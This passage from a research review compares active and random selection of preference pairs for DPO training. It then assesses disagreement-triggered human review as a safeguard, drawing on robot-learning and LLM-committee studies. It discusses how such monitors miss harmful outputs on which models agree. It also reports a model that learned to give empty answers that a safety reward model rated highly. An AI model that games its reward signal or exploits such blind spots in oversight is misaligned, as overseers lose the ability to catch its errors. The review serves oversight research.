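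Selecting the questions with the smallest margins beat random selection in four of the six rows, and doing so after filtering by entropy beat it in five. The largest gains, five to eight points, were on the WebInstruct test, which has only 156 problems. These gains persisted through most of the four rounds, which makes them more credible than a single score on that test.

### A retest with newer models

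*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Lee et al., 2026) reports the broadest comparison. It tests the combined rule, entropy and then margin, against pairs drawn at random from the same model's answers. The comparison uses four language models (Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma-2B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-7B) and data on harmlessness, helpfulness and following instructions.

Training was online, meaning the model kept producing new answers as it learned and the judge compared the latest ones. Oh and colleagues tried several judges: DeBERTa, a small, weak reward model; Skywork, a strong one with eight billion parameters; Beaver, a reward model specialized in safety; and three sizes of GPT-5. In each setting, the same judge labelled the training pairs and then measured the win rate, the share of test requests on which it preferred the trained model's answer to the starting model's. Each setting had three runs.

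The paper reports results for 27 combinations of model, dataset and judge, which this table groups by judge. The last column is the average difference in win rate, in percentage points. A negative number means random selection did better.

| Judge | Comparisons | Active ahead | Active minus random |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 9 | 2 | −4.5 |
| Beaver | 3 | 3 | +7.5 |
| Skywork | 9 | 5 | +0.5 |
| GPT-5 family | 6 | 0 | −7.6 |
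| All | 27 | 10 | −2.2 |

Random selection was ahead in 17 of the 27 cases. Active selection won the other ten, five of them by three points or less. In the remaining five, the random runs had standard deviations of 20 to 39 points, so one or two bad runs probably produced the gap.

The GPT-5 results count most against active selection, because these judges are the strongest in the study and the runs varied little. Random selection won all six comparisons, by 3 to 19 points. On the instruction data, Qwen2.5-7B won 49% to 52% of its comparisons with the starting model after active selection, so by the judge's standard it had learned almost nothing from the chosen pairs. After training on random pairs, it won 53% to 58%.

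### When training destroys the model

Win rates can also be misleading. Oh and colleagues tested the trained models on seven standard benchmarks of general ability, and under the DeBERTa judge some models won over 90% of comparisons but lost more than ten points of benchmark accuracy. In the clearest case, Gemma-2B learned from Beaver's judgements to give shorter and shorter answers. After 500 training steps, all 16 sampled answers were empty, and its win rate was above 70%. Beaver judges safety, so it may have rated empty answers highly because they can't be harmful.

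This matters for ActiveDPO, whose results on long answers used the same version of DeBERTa as the judge. Its gains are measured by that judge's reward, and Lin and colleagues report no test of the model's general ability.

Active selection seemed to protect one model from collapse. On the harmlessness data, Gemma-2B with random selection lost an average of 9.6 points of benchmark accuracy under Beaver and 12.4 under DeBERTa. With active selection, it gained 0.1 under Beaver and lost 0.4 under DeBERTa. The random runs under Beaver had a standard deviation of 15.9 points, about what three runs would give if one lost nearly 30 points and the others lost none. Oh and colleagues suggest that the filtering steadies training in fragile settings. They describe the gaps for Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B as far smaller, but in their own figures Llama-3.2-3B lost 11.5 points under DeBERTa with random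 selection and only 0.9 with active selection.

The protection doesn't carry over to the instruction data. With Skywork as judge, Gemma-2B and Qwen3-1.7B lost over nine points under both active and random selection. With DeBERTa, Llama-3.2-3B lost 9.4 points under active selection and gained 1.1 under random selection. Across all 27 comparisons, average losses of nine points or more occurred six times with random selection and three times with active selection. If each of these losses reflects a single failed run, there are too few to show that active selection is safer.

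### What the extra time buys

On one high-end graphics processor, a cycle of choosing pairs, labelling them and updating the model took 181 seconds with active selection and 9 seconds with random selection. The difference is about three minutes of machine time, while Gleave and Irving allowed five minutes for a person to compare two summaries. With models this small, a selection rule that reliably saved one or two human comparisons per cycle would probably pay for itself. The stronger objection to active selection is that it saved no comparisons. When the judges are models, labels cost so little that even a real saving might not cover the computation.

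### Did uncertainty fail?

Oh and colleagues describe the rule they tested as uncertainty-based, but only its entropy step selects for uncertainty, by picking requests to which the model could give many answers. The margin step then keeps the pairs about which the model is most confident, exactly as Muldrew and colleagues do. The retest is therefore fair to their combined rule, but it provides no evidence about selecting near-ties, the pairs about which the model is least confident. *CoAct*, the study in this section that did test near-ties, found them somewhat better than random pairs.

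Neither entropy nor margin specifically measures epistemic uncertainty, the kind that more labels can reduce. A request for a poem has high entropy because many different poems would be acceptable, and a label won't change that. A small margin can reflect either epistemic or aleatoric uncertainty, and a single model can't separate them.

Whether to prefer small or large reward margins probably depends on how noisy the labels are. Two solutions to a physics problem may have nearly equal rewards although one is right and the other wrong, and the judge's verdict shows which is which. Two equally polite replies to a casual question may differ only in wording, so the label is nearly random and training on it pushes the model in an arbitrary direction. This would explain why near-ties helped in the tests by Xu and colleagues, while InfoMax, the rule in *ActiveUltraFeedback* that favours uncertain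 winners, did worse than random selection with DPO. None of these studies compared small and large margins on the same data, so this explanation is a guess.

Choosing pairs with large margins has had mixed results. It worked for models under a billion parameters with at most 768 labels, and for Gemma-2B in the experiments of Lin and colleagues, but it failed on Llama-2-7B and in most of the retest. The number of labels may explain part of this. The training settings of Oh and colleagues imply about 10,000 labelled pairs per run, over ten times as many as Muldrew and colleagues used, and the latter's advantage on reviews was already shrinking between 256 and 768 labels. ActiveUltraFeedback also favoured pairs with a wide gap in quality and gained a lot, but it drew its answers from 30 different models. Two answers from the same model rarely differ as much, so a large margin between them may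 reflect little real difference.

### Strong priors and larger models

Oh and colleagues explain their result by arguing that a modern language model learns most of what it needs in pretraining, so the comparisons mainly adjust its style, and almost any varied sample will do that. The candidate answers also come from the model being trained, so even random pairs consist of texts it is likely to produce.

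This account predicts that active selection should help little, but it doesn't explain why selection did worse than random choice with every GPT-5 judge. Sampling bias is a plausible cause, because high-entropy requests are an unusual subset and the test requests weren't filtered that way. The account also fits poorly with Tamkin and colleagues' finding that pretrained models gained more from active selection than untrained ones. However, their labels clarified which task was intended, and preference comparisons may have no such ambiguity.

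The other studies partly support this. Lin and colleagues say that selection methods differ less on larger models. Xu and colleagues found that methods differed by only 1.3 points for Qwen3-4B on GSM8K, compared with 9 for the weaker Llama3-8B. But Qwen3-4B already solved 88% of those problems before training, so it had little room to improve. On the physics problems, where it began at 36%, the methods differed by nearly 10 points. The difference between methods seems to depend more on how much the model can still improve on the task than on its general strength.

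Oh and colleagues list several limits of their study. They tested only one active rule, and methods that seek variety, such as core-set selection or BADGE, might behave differently. Their data came from two collections and included no programming or long reasoning, the area where *CoAct* found its gains. Their largest model had seven billion parameters. At 70 billion and above, they say, stronger pretraining might shrink the benefit of selection further, or training might behave in ways not seen in small models. The labels in all four studies came from reward models or from GPT-4 and GPT-5, so none measured how many human comparisons these rules would save.

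## Can human review triggered by disagreement serve as a safeguard?

The studies so far used disagreement, or a single model's uncertainty, to choose which examples a person should label for training. Disagreement-triggered review would use the same signal to choose when a person should check a system already in use. Suppose five models each judge whether an automated assistant should make a payment. The assistant pays if all five approve, but waits for a person to review the case if their judgements differ by more than a set amount. The main attraction of this method is that nobody has to define every kind of harm in advance. It needs only several models and a person with time to review cases.

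### A guarantee from theory

The idea has a theoretical basis in research on imitation learning, in which a program learns to act as a demonstrator would. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, studied an imitator that acts from the beginning and never gets to restart after a mistake. It has a large set of candidate models of the demonstrator, each weighted by how well it predicted the demonstrator's past actions, and it consults only the most heavily weighted ones. For each possible action $a$, it takes the lowest probability that any of these top models gives. The lowest probabilities add up to less than 1 when the models disagree, and the imitator asks the demonstrator with the probability left over:

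$$q = 1 - \sum_a \min_{\pi}\, \pi(a)$$

Suppose there are two actions, and three top models give the first one probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2. The lowest probabilities are 0.2 for the first action and 0.1 for the second, so the imitator asks the remaining 70% of the time. If later evidence rules out the third model, the lowest probabilities become 0.8 and 0.1, and it asks 10% of the time.

Cohen and colleagues prove that their imitator has two properties a safeguard needs. Its requests for help become rarer over time, and an event that would be extremely unlikely with the demonstrator in charge stays unlikely with the imitator in charge. In their toy example, the imitator chose restaurants for three clients of a travel agency, who would leave if the choices stopped matching their tastes. Over 20 runs of about 12,300 choices each, it asked the demonstrator for help with roughly 490 choices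 per run, or 4%, and no client left.

The proofs assume that one of the candidate models is exactly the demonstrator. Cohen and colleagues concede that this is often unrealistic, and five trained networks won't include an exact copy of a person. The bounds are also very loose. One bound limits the sum, over all time steps, of the cubed probability of asking. With the toy example's settings, the limit is about $10^{50}$, although the sum can't exceed 32,768 in a run of 32,768 steps. The theory therefore gives some reason to think disagreement is a sensible trigger, but we can't use it to predict how many dangerous cases a small committee would miss.

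### Catching harm is not the same as saving labels

Active learning benchmarks measure a model's average accuracy for a given number of labels. Overlooking one useful example does little harm, because the model can usually learn the same thing from another. A safeguard has to get rare harmful cases to a reviewer within a fixed budget, and every case it misses goes ahead without review.

Some of the earlier findings about active learning also apply to human review. Disagreement correlates only weakly with error, at most 0.36 in Gleave and Irving's committees. Active selection has also done worse than random selection in many experiments, and a review trigger that did worse than random would waste reviewers' time on the wrong cases.

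It is also hard to find out in advance which rule is best for a safeguard, though for a different reason than in active learning. Comparing rules in active learning requires a separate set of labels for each one. For a safeguard, one randomly chosen set of reviewed cases is enough to test every rule, because each rule can score the same cases afterwards. But harmful cases are rare, so the set must be large. If one output in 10,000 is harmful, finding 30 harmful ones takes about 300,000 random reviews.

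The small gains on balanced image datasets matter much less for human review. A committee's half-point gain in average accuracy on CIFAR-10 is almost no help in estimating how many rare failures are among the 1% of cases with the most disagreement. If anything, the larger gains on datasets with rare classes are the better guide.

Two weaknesses of using disagreement to choose training data also matter less when it triggers human review. Disagreement can select many near-copies of one input, which wastes training labels, but near-copies of a fraudulent payment all need to be stopped. It can also select truly ambiguous inputs, whose labels teach a model very little, though a person may still be the right one to decide those cases.

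### A million outputs and ten thousand reviews

An invented example shows what is at stake. A system produces 1,000,000 outputs, of which 100 are harmful, and people can review 10,000.

| Which outputs people review | Harmful outputs caught | Harmful outputs that pass | Reviews per catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 at random | 1 on average | 99 | 10,000 |
| The top 10,000 on a score that places 30% of harmful outputs there | 30 | 70 | 333 |
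| The top 10,000 by disagreement, when members agree on every harmful output | 0 | 100 | none caught |

Random review catches no harmful outputs about 37% of the time. Review based on the score in the second row is 30 times as effective but still misses most harmful outputs. Review triggered by disagreement does worse than random review whenever fewer than 1% of the harmful outputs score in the top 1%, and the last row shows the extreme case.

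A weak correlation between disagreement and error can still be useful at the extremes. Suppose the two follow a joint normal distribution with the correlation that Gleave and Irving measured, and the 100 harmful outputs are the 100 largest errors. The 1% of outputs with the most disagreement would then contain about 17 of them. These assumptions are generous, because the correlation comes from comparisons of summaries and nobody has shown that it holds for the rarest and worst errors.

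Whether catching one harmful output is worth 333 reviews depends on the harm. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) describes this trade-off for a single language model that must either act on its own prediction or pass the case to a person. If a wrong action costs $c_w$ and a person's time costs $c_\ell$, passing the case on has the lower expected cost when the chance of being wrong is above $c_\ell / c_w$. By the same reasoning, the reviews in the second row are worthwhile if a harmful output costs more than 333 reviews, compared with more than 10,000 for random review.

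### Robots that ask for help

The most direct tests come from robot learning, where a person can take over while the robot is working. A committee of policies, networks that turn sensor readings into actions, trains on human demonstrations. The robot signals for help when the policies propose very different actions, and the person's corrections become new training data. The method therefore has to work both as a safeguard and as a way to select training data.

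*EnsembleDAgger* (Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2018) tested a doubt rule, which lets the learner act only when the variance of its committee's actions is below a threshold. The paper compared this with a discrepancy rule, which lets the learner act only when its action is close to the expert's. The task was to balance an inverted pendulum, using a committee of ten networks and a control formula as the expert. A run failed if the pendulum reached a state from which the expert could not recover.

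The doubt rule had no failures in 30 repetitions of six training runs, while both versions of the discrepancy rule had some. The discrepancy rule compares the learner directly with the expert, but a poorly trained learner sometimes agrees with the expert by chance in a dangerous state it has never seen. The discrepancy rule then leaves the learner in control, whereas the doubt rule hands over control because the state is unfamiliar.

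This comparison is limited evidence for a safeguard. With these thresholds, the doubt rule let the learner act in a much smaller part of the possible states, so some of its safety came from handing over more often. Zero failures in 180 runs is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 1.7%, far above the 0.01% in the example of a million outputs. Menda and colleagues didn't report a comparison with random handovers, although an earlier version of the method uses a weighted coin flip to decide who acts.

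The full EnsembleDAgger method requires the learner to pass both tests, which, according to *CubeDAgger* (2025), means the expert supplies an action at every time step. That may be acceptable during training, but a safeguard that needs a human answer to every case saves no human effort, so only the doubt rule can work as a trigger.

### When disagreement is not enough

Menda and colleagues assumed that familiar states are safe, and pointed out that this fails where the expert must often pass close to danger. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a robot bringing a fork to someone's mouth. The robot may have practised the movement many times, so its policies agree, but a small error can still do harm. ThriftyDAgger therefore requests human help either when the policies disagree or when a separate network, trained to estimate the chance of completing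 the task, predicts that the robot will probably fail.

The user sets a budget, and the method calculates its thresholds from it. With a budget of 1%, each threshold is the value that only 1% of earlier states exceeded, much as a review team might check the top 10,000 of a million outputs. In the main test, a simulated robot had to pick up a ring and thread it over a cylinder, with a person helping by keyboard. Hoque and colleagues also tested versions that used only one of the two signals.

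| Who or what triggers help | Interventions per episode in training | Success alone afterwards (100 trials) | Interventions per episode in use | Success with help (20 trials) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement only | 0.99 | 49% | 1.39 | 90% |
| Predicted failure only | 0.79 | 49% | 0.33 | 60% |
| Both (ThriftyDAgger) | 0.88 | 73% | 1.35 | 100% |
| A person watching throughout | 1.49 | 57% | 1.15 | 100% |
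| Predicted gap from the person's action (SafeDAgger) | 3.89 | 24% | 4.00 | 85% |
| The same, with longer interventions (LazyDAgger) | 1.46 | 48% | 1.73 | 55% |

The intervention counts cover successful episodes only.

The last column is the closest to a test of disagreement-triggered review. The robot trained with disagreement alone succeeded in 49% of trials without help and in 90% when it could ask for help. LazyDAgger had almost the same success without help and asked more often, but with help it reached only 55%. The timing of the requests therefore seems to matter, and requests triggered by disagreement were better timed than those triggered by LazyDAgger's rule.

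Adding the second signal helped in both respects, and the robot did as well when it requested help itself as when a person watched the whole time. During training, however, ThriftyDAgger used 43.6 human actions per successful episode, compared with 7.8 for disagreement alone, so some of its higher success may come from the extra teaching. Even 20 successes out of 20 are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 14%. Hoque and colleagues also did not test a version that asked for help at random moments, so we cannot separate the value of good timing from the value of any human help.

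In another test, ten people each supervised three simulated robots. With ThriftyDAgger, they played a card-matching game between the robots' requests for help. They were interrupted 7.9 times on average, and the robots completed 9.2 tasks. When the same people had to watch all three robots and decide when to step in, they intervened 10.6 times and the robots completed 5.1 tasks. A good trigger can therefore make better use of a person's attention than constant watching, at least when one person supervises several machines.

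### False alarms and missed dangers

Later studies by the designers of rival methods are less favourable. Lee, Kang and Kuo (2024), in *Diff-DAgger*, found that disagreement within a committee often reflects a choice between good options rather than uncertainty. In their simplest example, a robot can go around a circle clockwise or anticlockwise. Where the paths divide, some policies choose one way and some the other, so the variance is high although the place is familiar and both paths work. Their method uses a single policy and triggers a request for human help when the policy's training loss, computed on the action it proposes, is unusually high.

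Lee and colleagues trained policies that succeeded about half the time, ran 100 episodes of each task, and used the F1 score to measure how well requests for help matched failed episodes. The score combines the share of requests that came in failed episodes with the share of failed episodes that had a request. Their method's score, averaged over simulated tasks, was 42.7% higher than EnsembleDAgger's and 22.6% higher than ThriftyDAgger's. Disagreement in a language model committee would probably also be an unreliable sign of error, because two very different replies to a customer can both be acceptable.

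For a safeguard, missing a danger is worse than asking for help unnecessarily. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) includes examples of both errors from a driving simulator. In one, the car in front made a sudden right turn, but the committee's variance stayed below the threshold, so the system did not ask for help, although the expert would have stepped in. Later in training, the variance triggered a request on a curve that the car was handling well.

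An alternative, AIM, learns when to ask for help from cases in which the learner's action differed from the expert's. Every method had up to 2,000 steps with an expert involved, and trained networks took the place of human experts. The table shows the percentage of test runs that succeeded without help.

| Method | Driving | Finding a way through rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Expert demonstrates throughout | 33 | 1 |
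| Expert watches and steps in (HG-DAgger) | 61 | 20 |
| EnsembleDAgger | 60 | 38 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 58 | 42 |
| AIM | 82 | 63 |
| The expert itself | 84 | 78 |

Both committee methods learned far more than plain demonstration did from the same number of expert steps. In driving, they were no better than letting the expert choose when to step in, and ThriftyDAgger's risk estimate did not improve the results. The committee-trained drivers also kept differing from the expert for longer than AIM's did in states that called for sharp braking or steering, which are the kind a safeguard most needs to flag.

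*Reward-DAgger* (Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2026), the most recent comparison, used four tasks on a real robot arm with a human operator. In its method, a general-purpose model estimates task progress from video, and a person takes over if progress falls or stalls. After two rounds of learning, average success across the tasks rose from 49% to 64% with this method and from 49% to 53% with ThriftyDAgger. Each result for a single task is based on 20 attempts, so the differences on individual tasks are often small enough to be due to chance.

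Li and colleagues also measured the return on human effort, which is the success rate with help divided by one plus the share of attempts with human intervention. A robot that succeeded in every attempt but needed help each time would score 0.5. Over the four tasks and three rounds, ThriftyDAgger averaged 0.52 and the progress trigger averaged 0.63. Li and colleagues report that ThriftyDAgger often triggered human help in attempts that were going well, particularly in the early rounds.

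The progress trigger reacts only after something has gone wrong, which Li and colleagues say limits its use where failures are dangerous or hard to reverse. Disagreement within a committee can trigger review before the robot acts, but the disagreement thresholds may stop fitting when the models change, so they need resetting after each round of training.

Every method in these comparisons did best in the study that introduced it, so the exact rankings deserve little weight, but the pattern of errors is more consistent. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) likewise notes that ThriftyDAgger's effectiveness depends on the accuracy of both its signals. The robots also failed in a quarter to four fifths of their attempts before extra training, so these studies can't show what a committee would do when one case in 10,000 is harmful.

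### What language models add

A committee of language models can fail in more ways. For example, the models can make the same mistakes even when different companies trained them. *Act or Escalate?* tested models on decisions such as loan approval and content moderation and found that they varied a great deal in how readily they passed cases to a person. However, the study had each model judge its own prediction and did not test a committee.

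*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared language models with human coders who had sorted texts into categories. The models disagreed with one another much more on texts that had also divided the humans, so their disagreement is partly a sign of an unclear text or unclear instructions. If disagreement triggered review, reviewers would receive many cases they can't settle. That might be useful if those cases need a policy decision, but it uses up the budget if the aim is to find errors.

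Errors that the models share are harder to catch because they produce no disagreement. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) found that language models agreed with one another considerably more than with people on whether an argument had changed someone's mind. *To Facilitate or Not to Facilitate* (2026) counted 36 comments in online discussions for which no human rater agreed with the models' majority. Both tasks are subjective, so the models weren't necessarily wrong in every case, but review triggered by disagreement among the models would have missed many of the cases where they differed from people.

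### The case for and against

The strongest argument for disagreement-triggered review is the time it saves. At five minutes per case, reviewing a million outputs would take more than 83,000 hours, while reviewing 10,000 would take about 830. Choosing those 10,000 with a score only weakly related to harm can still find many times more harmful outputs than choosing them at random. A committee can score every output before the system acts, without examples of past disasters. The robot experiments suggest that its requests for review come at useful moments when failures are common and involve unfamiliar situations.

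The argument against relying on disagreement to trigger review is that agreement is weak evidence of safety. Ensemble members are likely to agree on harmful cases in familiar situations, like the fork near the mouth. Adding members trained on the same data would do little about this, though adding a different kind of signal did help in Hoque and colleagues' ring task. Reviewers would also spend time on harmless ambiguous cases that they could spend on real errors. Even in the favourable row of the example, a reviewer would see 333 cases for every harmful one, and a tired reviewer would miss some of the harmful ones.

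These objections rule out treating committee agreement as permission for a dangerous action, but they are much weaker against using disagreement to add reviews that wouldn't otherwise happen. For actions that could do severe and irreversible harm, a fixed rule that always requires human approval doesn't depend on the committee. For the many other actions, disagreement is one reasonable way to rank cases for review, preferably alongside a direct estimate of the chance of failure.

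### Random review as an audit

Whichever trigger a team uses, it has reason to reserve part of its review budget for randomly chosen outputs. A trigger selects unusual cases by design, so the share of harmful outputs among them can't be used to estimate the share among the rest. A random sample gives an unbiased estimate of the failure rate, including failures on which all ensemble members agree.

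Suppose a team reviews the 9,000 outputs with the highest disagreement and 1,000 picked at random from the other 991,000. Each harmful output in the random sample represents an estimated 991 harmful outputs among those 991,000. Cutting the triggered reviews from 10,000 to 9,000 would lose at most about three of the 30 catches, provided the 1,000 dropped outputs, which have the lowest disagreement scores of the 10,000, are also the least likely to be harmful.

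The estimate is unbiased but very noisy when harm is rare. If 73 harmful outputs remain among the 991,000, the random sample will contain none of them about 93% of the time, and the team will estimate zero. Otherwise it will usually contain one, and the estimate will be 991. These estimates average out to the correct number only over many samples, so the team has to pool results over many months. If reviewers find nothing harmful in 1,000 random outputs, the rate is probably below 0.3%, which could still mean up to 3,000 harmful outputs in a million.

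Random review is much better at revealing a large failure that the committee shares. If an update made all five models wrong in the same way on 1% of outputs, the disagreement scores might not change at all, but the 1,000 random reviews would contain about ten of these errors.

A company that uses language models to decide which home-care workers to contact has tried a similar design. *Iterate on an LLM, Serve on an SLM* (2026) describes how the company trained a small model to take over decisions from a larger system, then asked a professional scheduler to judge 192 of 880 test cases without knowing which system had made each decision. The scheduler reviewed all 77 cases where the two systems disagreed and 115 of the 803 where they agreed.

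Disagreements made up 40% of the sample but only 9% of all cases, so the analysis weighted each group by its true size. Each agreed approval in the sample counted as 8.6 cases, each agreed rejection as 4.8, and each disagreement as one. Among the disagreements, the scheduler sided with the small model 48 times and with the existing decisions 29 times.

The small model's rate of wrong approvals looked unchanged when measured against the larger system's answers, but measured against the human scheduler's, it was 27.3%, compared with 19.9% for the existing decisions. However, the small model also wrongly rejected far fewer people. A single scheduler's judgement is an imperfect standard, and according to the study, people generally contact fewer workers than language models do, even when all the candidates are suitable.
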